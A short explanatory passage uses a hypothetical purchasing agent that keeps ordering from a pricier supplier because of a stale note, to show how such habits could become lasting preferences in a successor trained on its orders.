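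Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent to buy paper from the cheapest supplier. During a strike the agent has to use a more expensive one, Harris, and it writes in its notes, "Order from Harris." A month after the strike ends, it reads the note and orders from Harris again. An auditor who saw only the invoices might conclude that the agent had come to prefer Harris, but it would return to the cheapest supplier if the note were deleted. If the company had meanwhile used a year of these orders to train the agent's successor, any preference for Harris that the successor learned would be stored in its weights, and deleting the note would not remove it.
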